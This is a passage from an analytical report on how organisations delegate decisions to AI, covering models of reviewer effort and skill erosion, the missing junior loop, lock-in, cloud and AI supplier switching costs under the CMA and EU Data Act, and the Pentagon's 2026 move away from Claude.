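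Wrong overrides are a problem when the reviewer has less information about the case than the system. Suppose the system is right about 95% of payments, a clerk working alone is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of payments, and the system is right in 83% of those disagreements. A clerk who wants the right answer should accept the system's decision whenever they disagree, so her power to override doesn't improve accuracy, however conscientious she is.

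Her power to overrule the system regains its value if she knows something the system doesn't. Suppose she phones the contractor before judging a payment, and so gets 99% of such payments right. If she and the system disagree after the call, the system is right only 16% of the time, so she should overrule it. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of a case is unlikely to have such knowledge. She needs a separate source of information and the time to use it.

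*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that uses statistical learning to continually adjust how much authority an organisation delegates to an AI model, based on how well the model performs. Such a policy depends on finding out how decisions turned out, and an organisation whose reviewers approve almost everything may have few independent checks to learn from.

### When a better system makes people try less

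In "The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence" (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans consider an organisation that can let either an AI or a person make the final decision. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely. The person has preferences of their own but can study the case, and will do so only if the effort is likely to be worthwhile. In the model, an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the person the final say. It also invests less in making the AI reliable and may even adopt a biased AI.

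Reliability can backfire here too, as it did when the payment clerk stopped phoning contractors after an upgrade. A person studies each case and finds the right answer with probability x. When they don't find it, the AI's answer stands, and it is right with probability r. Suppose the person tries less as the AI improves, so that x = 0.8 × (1 − r):

| AI is right | Person finds the answer | Decisions that are right |
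|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% |

An AI that is right half the time leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI, and one that is right three quarters of the time only breaks even.

The share of right decisions is lowest, at about 69%, when the AI is right 37.5% of the time, so any improvement to an AI that is right half the time helps. A much less reliable AI can still be preferable, because one that is right 20% of the time leads to 71% right decisions, slightly more than the 70% from one that is right half the time.

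The argument for a worse AI therefore applies to mediocre systems and weakens as they become very good. But with the 90% system, the person finds the answer only a tenth as often as they did alone. This matters if the system's remaining errors are the serious ones, or if people keep their skill only by using it.

### When local knowledge can move

Real authority goes to whoever has the relevant information, so it matters whether that information can be passed to someone else. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work because so much useful knowledge is held by people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can turn such knowledge into data.

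One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is a chain of cafés. A local manager can learn what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort, so she makes it only if she benefits. If she owns the café, her knowledge keeps its value even if she falls out with the chain. She loses that protection if the chain owns the café, and so has less reason to learn. The chain gains nothing from owning it, because the ovens are of little use without her knowledge. They conclude that the manager should own the café as long as her knowledge can't be transferred.

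Now suppose that AI infers the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records. Headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens and coordinate all the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let s be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is better whenever

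λ > 1 + 3s.

If s is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. With N cafés, of which headquarters has the capacity to coordinate only M, the condition becomes

λ > (N/M) × (1 + s(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same s, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle all 100. So AI favours the centre in two ways, by making knowledge portable and by raising M. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be better even when they fail.

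Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields explained that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". But information technology doesn't always centralise decisions. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) found that technologies that give local staff better information went with more local autonomy, while those that make communication easier went with less. AI can both give local staff better information and make communication easier.

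Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations and turbulent times, and that laws or public preferences may reserve some decisions for them. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

If only one clerk knows which contractor always bills twice, she has real authority over that contractor's invoices. She loses it once the system has learned the pattern from her corrections. The company may well gain, since the knowledge stays when she leaves. Experts who check a system's work produce the data that trains their replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. The next clerk then has less reason to acquire the knowledge.

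### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to people's skill as they hand over work to AI. Skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The term before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster the more skill they already have but more slowly as they approach full skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start learning. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a companion equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill and when others around them delegate.

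The two equations feed each other. As skill falls, the AI's advantage grows, so people delegate more and practise less. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and found that average skill fell sharply within a narrow range of AI capability:

| AI capability, K | Average human skill, H |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. To compare real systems with it, they divided AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by expert human scores. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and at least 0.94 for later models. They call these values upper bounds. Passing a bar exam is very different from doing a lawyer's job, so the ratios do not prove that professional skills are already collapsing. Park and colleagues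 also say that existing evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis.

They then tested a rule that reserves part of the work for people, with AI capability at 0.90:

| Share of work reserved for people | Average human skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues report that reserving 20% preserves 92% more skill than doing nothing, but this still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Of the policies they tried, only the 40% rule exceeds 0.5, their threshold for resilience.

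A firm could instead concentrate the same amount of practice in a fifth of its staff, who would do all their work without AI. If they resisted the temptation to delegate, the equation implies that their skill would climb towards 1. With everyone else at about 0.16, the average would be roughly 0.33, close to the result of the 20% rule. But the firm would have a group of experts who could check the system or take over from it, which is more useful than a whole staff that is equally out of practice.

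### Whether people can start again

Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that learning from near zero proceeds at a rate of α × ε, so recovery takes on the order of 1/(αε), or 100/α. However, this is only the speed at the very start. Each gain in skill makes the next one faster. If nobody delegates, the equation gives the time needed to climb from zero to a skill of h as

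t = ln[(h + ε)/(ε(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε)).

Reaching 0.9 takes about 6.7/α, a fifteenth of the time the paper's reasoning suggests. The paper's sensitivity test supports the shorter estimate, since making ε 25 times smaller lengthened recovery only 2.8-fold, from 28 to 78 time units.

Park and colleagues fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries and got α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, apparently per year. At that learning rate, raising skill from zero to 0.9 would take 6.7/α, or about 520 years. But forgetting is slow too. A decade of complete delegation would lower skill only from 0.64, their estimate for the average rich country in 2003, to 0.61, and about eight years of practice would restore it. The fit is weak evidence about whether delegation causes skill loss, because it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and many other things affect school results.

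A skill could disappear in a decade at the much faster forgetting rate fitted to data on doctors performing colonoscopies. But the estimate that recovery would take centuries is based on different evidence, from schools, which doesn't show how quickly doctors relearn.

The slow start comes from the factor H + ε, the assumption that people learn in proportion to the skill that remains. Suppose instead that newcomers can learn from scratch at a normal pace:

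dH/dt = α(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

Without delegation, skill now takes 2.3/α to rise from zero to 0.9, and learning is fastest at the beginning. There is no longer a trap, because people recover whenever they return to the work, however far their skill has fallen.

This version better describes a trainee accountant, who starts with no skill but learns at the usual speed because she has teachers, textbooks and real accounts to work on. Park and colleagues' version makes more sense if H stands for the supply of teachers, because a trade with no practitioners, manuals or equipment left would be very slow to rebuild. Whether skill loss is irreversible therefore depends largely on whether the means of teaching survive, and preserving them costs much less than keeping a whole workforce in practice. Park and colleagues recommend maintaining training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

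In a simulation where newcomers always arrived with a skill of 0.5, skill still declined, though more slowly. But the AI remained available, and the newcomers delegated to it like everyone else. The simulation therefore shows that newcomers don't prevent the decline while the AI is in use, but it doesn't test whether they could reverse it after people stopped using the AI. At the simulation's turnover of 2% per step, newcomers would make up half the population after about 35 steps without the AI. Average skill would then be at least 0.25, even if nobody had learned anything on the job.

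### The missing junior loop

Newcomers need something to practise on, and the work that used to train them is often the first to be automated. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, the stock of human experience, S, changes at the rate

δ × Tₑ^γ × (Tₘ + σTₛ)^(1−γ) − d × S.

Here Tₑ is time spent on education, Tₘ on routine work and Tₛ on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulation is, γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. The constant δ sets the overall speed of learning.

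Education and practice multiply each other, so neither can fully replace the other. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a trainee who spends 4 hours a week studying and 16 on routine work gains √(4 × 16) = 8 units of experience. With one hour of routine work she gains 2, and with none she gains nothing, however much she studies. If she replaced the routine work with 16 hours on a simulator with σ = 0.5, she would gain 5.7. Catalini and colleagues think AI could provide very good simulators, but trainees would then have to pay to practise instead of earning a wage while they learn.

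Unlike in Park and colleagues' equation, learning here doesn't depend on how much experience remains, so it returns to full speed as soon as practice resumes. The stock of experience still takes a long time to refill. If 5% of experience disappears each year through retirement and forgetting, half the shortfall remains after 14 years. Experience declines just as gradually, so a firm that stops training juniors still has 61% of its experience ten years later and may not notice a problem.

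The equation may be too optimistic about recovery. Catalini and colleagues explain that juniors learn by working beside experts, who show them which details matter. If so, juniors should learn more slowly when fewer experts remain. A profession that waits until its last experts retire would then face something closer to Park and colleagues' trap.

### Why skilled people may stop checking

People may be able to check an AI's work and still not do it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies for using AI. They range from challenging an answer until you could defend the conclusion yourself to accepting answers by default. In between, people develop ideas jointly with the AI, audit its output before using it, or check only when the stakes are high.

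Hila argues that careful use can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to do what leaves them all worse off. For two analysts competing for work, the payoffs might be as follows, with the first analyst's payoff given first:

| | Second analyst checks | Second analyst doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First analyst doesn't check | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

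Each analyst does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. When most people don't check, those who still do fall behind on output and feel pressure to stop. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in".

To describe it, Hila modifies Arthur's model of increasing returns. The benefit of delegating when n people do so is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required and r is the gain from doing what others do. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose C is 1 and r is 0.01. If quality drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as the number of users rises from 50 to 100, each user's benefit still rises from 1.4 to 1.6. Delegation becomes more attractive even as the work gets worse.

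The argument depends on careless work passing for careful work. If clients can easily spot errors, or if analysts bear the consequences of their errors, the careful analyst wins the contract and there is no dilemma. Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and offers no data on how often it holds. The proposed remedies change the payoffs through rules on disclosing AI use and recording sources, backed by audits and penalties. Hila also considers it plausible that a minority will keep checking, which would prevent complete lock-in.

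### Two other meanings of irreversible dependence

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a result they call the irreversibility of automation, which doesn't involve lost skills. In their model, a firm gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, including a charge for risk. Suppose two clerks cost 7,000 euros a month plus 500 for expected errors, while a system costs 5,000 plus 1,500. The firm chooses the system, at 6,500 euros against 7,500. It never goes back to the clerks as long as the system's cost doesn't rise, the clerks' costs and the organisation's constraints stay fixed, and switching costs are negligible.

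This result is nearly a tautology, since the cheaper option stays cheaper. Banerjee and Singh write that "irreversibility is not absolute". The result also differs from lock-in, because the firm would choose the system again every month. If the supplier raised its price by 2,000 euros, the model's firm would rehire the clerks immediately and save 1,000 euros a month. A firm that had to spend 40,000 euros on rebuilding the team would need 40 months to recover the cost, so it would keep the system if it planned only three years ahead.

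Banerjee and Singh's model also applies to the proposal to reserve work for people. If a rule requires a minimum share of human work and people cost more than AI, the firm keeps exactly that minimum. It would exceed the minimum only if it valued fallback capacity, and the model leaves out that value unless it is included in the charge for risk.

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "lock-in" more broadly to mean heavy reliance on AI that erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and that leaves society vulnerable when AI systems fail. They argue that this dependence is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it far more dangerous. Their argument draws on scenarios, which can show how an outage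 might cause harm but not how dependent people have become. They want AI safety researchers to treat dependence as a problem in its own right, and they offer guidance for each level on reducing and preparing for the risk before the dependence becomes irreversible.

### What researchers could measure

The models of authority predict that reviewers will spend less time on each case and override less often as a system improves. A low override rate by itself is poor evidence of a problem, since a reviewer who knows less than the system is right to defer to it. A better test is to plant known errors and measure how many of them reviewers catch, with and without a separate source of information. If reviewers miss errors they could have found by making a phone call, the problem is a lack of effort, but if they still miss them after the call, it is more likely to be a lack of skill.

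Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Autonomy is harder to measure than firm size. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) notes that no validated measure exists of how firms divide decision rights between people and AI. Existing measures cover how much autonomy workers feel they have or how much the technology does, but not who actually decides.

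Skill is easier to test, by having people work without the system at regular intervals. How quickly they improve at each stage after the system is withdrawn would help to decide between the learning models. In Park and colleagues' equation, people who have lost nearly all their skill improve very slowly at first and fastest when they are about halfway back. If people can learn from scratch at a normal pace, they improve fastest at the start. Monthly tests could distinguish these patterns, which a single test after a year would miss. Comparing people's skill across many tasks that AI does with varying ability would show whether skill drops suddenly near a threshold or declines steadily.

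The missing junior loop should show up first in the number of trainees and only years later in the number of people qualified to check the work. Employers could track both, along with how long it takes to train a replacement.

Researchers can test for lock-in by observing what firms do when a price increase makes an automated system more expensive than human work. If firms quickly rehire people, they were using the system because it was cheaper. If they keep paying for it, researchers can ask what it would cost the firms to return to human work, and how much of that cost comes from lost skills.

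## Market data and surveys on changing cloud and AI suppliers

Price changes can also show how hard it is for customers to leave one supplier for another. The share of customers who leave each year is much less informative, because satisfied customers stay too. Suppose two payroll services charge the same price, and each is worth 10 euros a month more than the other to half the firms in a town. Even if switching is free, no firm switches, because each already uses the service it prefers. Firms would also stay if the services were identical but leaving cost 5,000 euros. If one service then became 15 euros a month cheaper, the other's satisfied customers would switch and gain 5 euros a month. Locked-in customers would stay, because they would need nearly 28 years to recover the cost of leaving.

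Real price changes are seldom so simple, so economists also compare old customers with new ones, who face the same prices but have no existing service to leave. If 80% of a service's old customers stay after a price rise, but only 30% of similar new customers choose it, most of those who stay probably have reasons other than liking it best.

### Inertia in health insurance

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, compared the health plans of new and existing employees at a large American firm. One year the firm changed its plans and required every employee to choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, although its price relative to the others had changed a lot. New recruits still had to choose, and they often avoided plans that similar colleagues kept.

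Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments, but the price changes made one plan worse than the other for some employees, whatever medical care they later needed. Only about a tenth of those employees left the worse plan in the first year. Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee about 2,000 dollars a year.

That figure includes the bother of filling in forms, the time it takes to compare plans and the failure to notice that prices had changed, so it is not purely a switching cost. A reminder might prompt an employee who had not noticed to switch, but it would not help a firm that has to rewrite its software before it can leave.

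Handel also found that helping people to choose better could leave them worse off overall, because healthy employees would move to the cheaper plans and push up the price of the generous plan for those who stayed. Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021), in *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, reached the opposite conclusion for California's public insurance exchange, where four insurers dominate. They estimated the cost of inertia at 44% of the average premium. Without inertia, premiums would fall by 13.2% because insurers would lose market power, and this would outweigh the harm from healthier people leaving. The California result is the better guide to cloud services, where a few suppliers also dominate but a customer who leaves doesn't make the others more expensive to serve, as a healthy person leaving an insurance plan does.

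### The British cloud investigation

Many AI systems run on cloud services, which let organisations rent processing power, storage and software tools instead of owning the computers. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for almost two years and published its decision in July 2025. According to its *Summary of final decision* (2025), fewer than 1% of customers change cloud supplier each year. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had between 5% and 10%.

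Market shares can change even when almost no customers switch. British spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 to reach £10.5 billion in 2024, so nearly two thirds of the 2024 total was spending added since 2020. Microsoft gained share over this period while AWS lost some. Suppliers can therefore compete hard for new work while facing little risk of losing the work they already host, as the models of locked-in pricing predict.

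The CMA concluded that customers were locked in, based on more than the switching rate. Many customers told it that the costs of moving outweighed the benefits, and Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. High returns can also come from economies of scale, so they are less direct evidence than Handel's comparison. But customers' complaints about the cost of leaving make contentment a much less plausible explanation for the 1% switching rate.

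Cloud suppliers charge egress fees for transferring data out of their systems. The CMA found that these fees most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. The cost of technical barriers is harder to estimate. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a customer may have to rewrite an application before it runs elsewhere. Staff who know one cloud may not know another, and an application that uses two clouds can run slowly because data has to travel between them.

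Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount in return for a discount. Suppose a company gets 10% off if it spends a million euros a year at list prices, so that it pays 900,000. If it moves a fifth of the work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays 800,000 for the rest. The move saves money only if the rival charges less than 100,000 euros for work with a list price of 200,000. The CMA found that rivals could still compete profitably against such agreements in their current form. For instance, a customer that commits only part of its expected spending can move the remainder without losing the discount.

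The UK's Competition and Markets Authority calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not estimate how much they actually overpay. It also concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms make some Microsoft software more expensive or worse on rival clouds, which gives customers who depend on that software another reason to stay with Microsoft's cloud.

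The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. Microsoft replied that the cloud market had never been so competitive and that the CMA had ignored Google, which was growing fast, in its recommendations. Amazon called further intervention unwarranted.

In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open that case for the time being. It instead accepted voluntary changes, listed in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Microsoft and AWS agreed to give departing British customers at least 180 days to transfer their data for free, up from 60 and 90 days respectively. The offer also covers customers who move only one service. Customers who use several clouds at once will pay no more than cost for transfers between them, and the companies are building direct connections between their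 data centres.

Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents the changes as an answer to the CMA's concerns, but the CMA wrote that their effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and promised to review progress after six months. It saw no material progress on licensing, so it announced a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software, to begin in May.

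### How often firms change AI models

Firms replace AI models far more often than they change clouds. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it.

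But a replacement can come from the same supplier, and probably most do. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to another model from their existing supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if a low switching rate persuades investors that Anthropic's customers will stay. Its figures are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this market. Even so, 11% is more than ten times the CMA's rate for cloud services.

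Among Marshall's respondents whose companies had replaced an AI model, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Another 13% called it almost effortless. For 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

People who haven't tried to change AI supplier seem too optimistic about how easy it is. In a survey of 542 American executives by the software company Zapier, reported by Pipeline, 89% believed they could switch within four weeks. Two thirds had attempted a migration, and 58% of those said it failed or took much more effort than they had expected. Zapier has an interest in reporting that migrations go badly, because it sells software that sits between companies and their AI models and promotes it as the way to make switching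 easy, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate executives' confidence.

Stacklok, a company that sells tools for running AI agents, surveyed 520 technical leaders, who were much more pessimistic. Only 8% relied on a single supplier, yet 57% expected a full migration to take four months or more. Stacklok asked about a full migration, which may explain part of the difference, and technical leaders probably know better than executives what the work involves. Stacklok also benefits from pessimism about switching. *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026), which it published, describes the large suppliers' agent platforms as walled gardens where "switching is the one thing that is never cheap", and argues for the kind of independence that Stacklok sells.

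Using several AI suppliers has become normal in big companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, conducted for the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz. Stacklok cites the firm's figure that 81% use three or more model families, and a chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share rising from 68% to 81%. With only 100 companies, sampling error alone could shift the 81% by about eight points either way.

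A company that uses one model to write code, another to answer customers and a third to search documents may have three suppliers but no tested substitute for any of them, so it isn't necessarily multi-homing. It would be in a much stronger position to switch if two models already answered customers' questions, even if it used no others.

Many firms do not choose the AI models they use. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) describes a study of 3,044 corporate software environments by the security company Snyk. Nearly half of the companies had no declared AI model in their own code and used AI through other firms' services and tools. Such a company may have to replace a whole product to change the model inside it. Four suppliers accounted for about 71% of the models Snyk could identify.

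### Why the model is easy to replace and the workflow is not

Many companies send their requests through a gateway, software that passes each request to the model the company has selected. An engineer can then change models by editing one line. This works well for a single task whose answer is easy to check, such as reading the total on an invoice.

Switching models becomes a problem when a system performs many steps in a row. If a new model handles each step of a ten-step process acceptably 98% of the time, the whole process works only 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. The old model may have been no better when the company first installed it, but engineers have since adjusted the instructions and added checks wherever it went wrong, and the new model will go wrong in other places.

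Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that a company will probably see bigger differences from changing the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls the tools it can use, than from switching between leading models. Several models may therefore be good enough for a job, but switching can still be expensive because each model needs its own adjustments and the company has paid for only one set.

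IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* and TechTrenches' *Vendor Lock-In Is Measured in Time, Not Money* describe which parts are hardest to move:

| Part of the system | What a change of model requires |
|---|---|
| A general chat model | Selecting the new model and repeating the tests |
| Instructions written for one model | Checking how the new model interprets them and rewriting some |
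| A model trained further on the company's own examples | Training the replacement again |
| An index that finds documents by meaning | Processing every document again and rebuilding the index |
| Records of past test results | Running the old tests again, since earlier scores describe the old model |

Changing the embedding model behind a document index can break search without anyone noticing. An embedding model turns each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Another model's lists may look the same but use a different scheme. If a company changes the model without reprocessing its documents, the search still returns results, but they are meaningless. TechTrenches estimates that replacing one such model for dozens of clients would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, although the model itself costs two cents per million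 tokens (small chunks of text).

Companies can limit these costs while they build a system. The payments company PayPal decided to do less additional training of models after finding that it had to repeat the work for every new one. Engineers at 6sense, which sells sales software, keep a large set of tests that they can run on any replacement model. Maintaining these tests adds a monthly cost, but it also helps the company notice when its current model gets worse.

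Low initial prices can tempt firms to skip this preparation. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that suppliers usually subsidise AI tools, so people across an organisation start using them and the IT department then has to maintain what they have built. The low introductory price in the two-period model may therefore encourage customers to create switching costs they would have avoided at full price.

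A British housing programme shows how long it can take to leave a supplier. In 2022 the software company Palantir offered the government a free system for housing Ukrainian refugees, and it was running within nine days. After six free months, the government signed a contract for £4.5 million and later renewed it for £5.5 million. By September 2025 the government had its own replacement, which TechTrenches reports saves millions of pounds a year. The government was able to leave, which Palantir says proves there was no lock-in, but the replacement wasn't ready until three and a half years had passed.

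### People who use several chatbots

People who use a chatbot at home can switch very quickly because they have no workflow to rebuild and can usually try a rival for free. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon as the Pentagon was moving to drop Anthropic's Claude, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on one Saturday as on the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

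The one-day jump in uninstalls shows that many people could leave on a day's notice, but not how many stayed away. Some may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser, and many people who downloaded Claude probably kept both. Researchers can't distinguish switching from multi-homing using download charts alone. They would need to follow the same people for months and record how much they used each chatbot.

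Anthropic lets users import memories from other assistants into Claude. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers about them and gives the answer to Claude. This reduces one of the obstacles that Dorri and Zwick expect to keep users from changing assistants. The import carries over facts such as a user's job or preferred style, but Claude receives only a summary of years of conversation, and the old assistant may leave things out. European data protection law gives people a right to move the data they provided from one service to another, but this right doesn't generally cover what the first service inferred from that data.

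Free multi-homing also makes accumulated memory less of a barrier to switching, since someone who divides their conversations between two assistants gives neither a complete record. However, the convenience of one assistant with a complete record gives people a reason to use only one. Chatbots that manage a user's calendar, email and payments would create switching costs much closer to those a company faces.

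### What happens when leaving gets cheaper

Telephone numbers are an unusually clear test of whether portability lowers prices. American businesses that advertised a toll-free 800 number used to lose it if they changed telephone company. They had printed the number on catalogues and lorries, so changing it could cost far more than they would save on calls. In May 1993 a new shared database let them keep their numbers when they switched.

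Switching costs can in theory raise or lower prices, because they give a supplier reason both to overcharge existing customers and to offer new ones a discount. Brian Viard's "Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?" (2007) compared AT&T's prices for large business customers before and after toll-free numbers became portable between carriers. AT&T cut its prices for toll-free services after the change, so the incentive to overcharge had been stronger. This was true even though the market was growing quickly, which should have made new customers especially valuable.

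The 1993 reform worked partly because customers mainly stood to lose their phone numbers, since a call sounds the same whichever company carries it. A business that changes AI suppliers can take every document with it and still find that the new system handles them differently. A right to export data therefore removes a smaller share of switching costs than the right to keep a phone number did.

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud suppliers to let customers leave on no more than two months' notice and normally to complete the move within another 30 days. Suppliers of basic infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results on the new service. Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from that date they may charge nothing. The ban covers fees for transferring data out,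 but not penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Suppliers have already changed their terms. The CMA reports that in September 2025 Microsoft began charging customers in Britain and the EU no more than cost for standard transfers to other clouds used alongside its own. AWS published the formats in which customers can export data from more than 200 services. It is too early to know what ending charges completely will do, but one early sign is discouraging. By March 2024 Google, AWS and Microsoft were all waiving exit fees for departing customers, subject to conditions, yet in July 2025 the CMA still put annual switching below 1%. Some of its data may predate those offers, and the offers' short deadlines and requirement to leave altogether may have put customers off.

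The invoice example suggests why free data transfer may have little effect on its own. Even without any data costs or the contract fees that the Data Act would leave in place, the company's move would cost 25,000 euros instead of 32,000. That is still more than it could save within a year, so it would stay if it looked only one year ahead. Free transfer could change the decision for a customer with huge archives and simple software.

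CMA officials expect AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work in a cloud migration "at least to a degree", which would make the legal right to leave more useful. They have also asked Microsoft and AWS to report how many customers use the new switching programmes. Prices are a better test than uptake of whether a remedy works, because customers benefit if their supplier has to charge less now that they could leave, even if almost none of them leave.

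## Forced withdrawals, bans and outages

Customers who change supplier voluntarily are likely to be those for whom it is cheap. Suppose three firms would each gain 10,000 euros by leaving a supplier, but leaving would cost them 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 euros respectively. Only the first firm would leave. A researcher who studied voluntary departures would put the cost of leaving at 5,000 euros, although the average for the three firms is 25,000. If a regulator shut the supplier down, all three would have to move, and the researcher could observe the two larger costs as well. This difference matters a lot in a market such as cloud services, where fewer than 1% of customers switch each year.

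A forced withdrawal can cost much more or much less than a planned exit. A firm that loses its system overnight has no time to test a replacement, so it may pay more than it would have with a year's notice. But if the system comes back the next day, staff can postpone the work that needs it, and they still remember how to do the rest by hand. People who expect the system to return also have little reason to rebuild workflows that will soon work again.

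### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the United States Department of Defense had to give up Claude, the Anthropic AI model that its classified work relied on. Claude was the first model the military approved for classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

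Reuters reported, in an article carried by Military Times, that in the first weeks of the change some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and the agents they had built to sift through data. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

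A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Waiting could be sensible. If, for example, rebuilding a workflow costs $100,000 and there is a 40% chance of a settlement, waiting saves an expected $40,000, so it is worthwhile unless the delay costs more than that. The reluctance in March is therefore weak evidence that Claude was very hard to replace, because people would also have had reason to wait if replacing it were only moderately expensive.

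In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the department declared that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

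The process took a little over seven months, overrunning the deadline by more than five weeks. It was still much faster than Saunders's estimate would suggest. The department controls its own security approvals and may have hurried them, and some of the replacement models may already have been partway through approval.

It is harder to establish when Maven, the most important system, moved. The software company Palantir operates Maven, which is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to sort satellite images and drone footage, and they fed data from it into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Reuters's sources said in March that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had come from Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

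Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC (in a report republished by MyJoyOnline) that the department was still using Claude for intelligence work and in operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement. They also said Claude was embedded in Palantir's platform.

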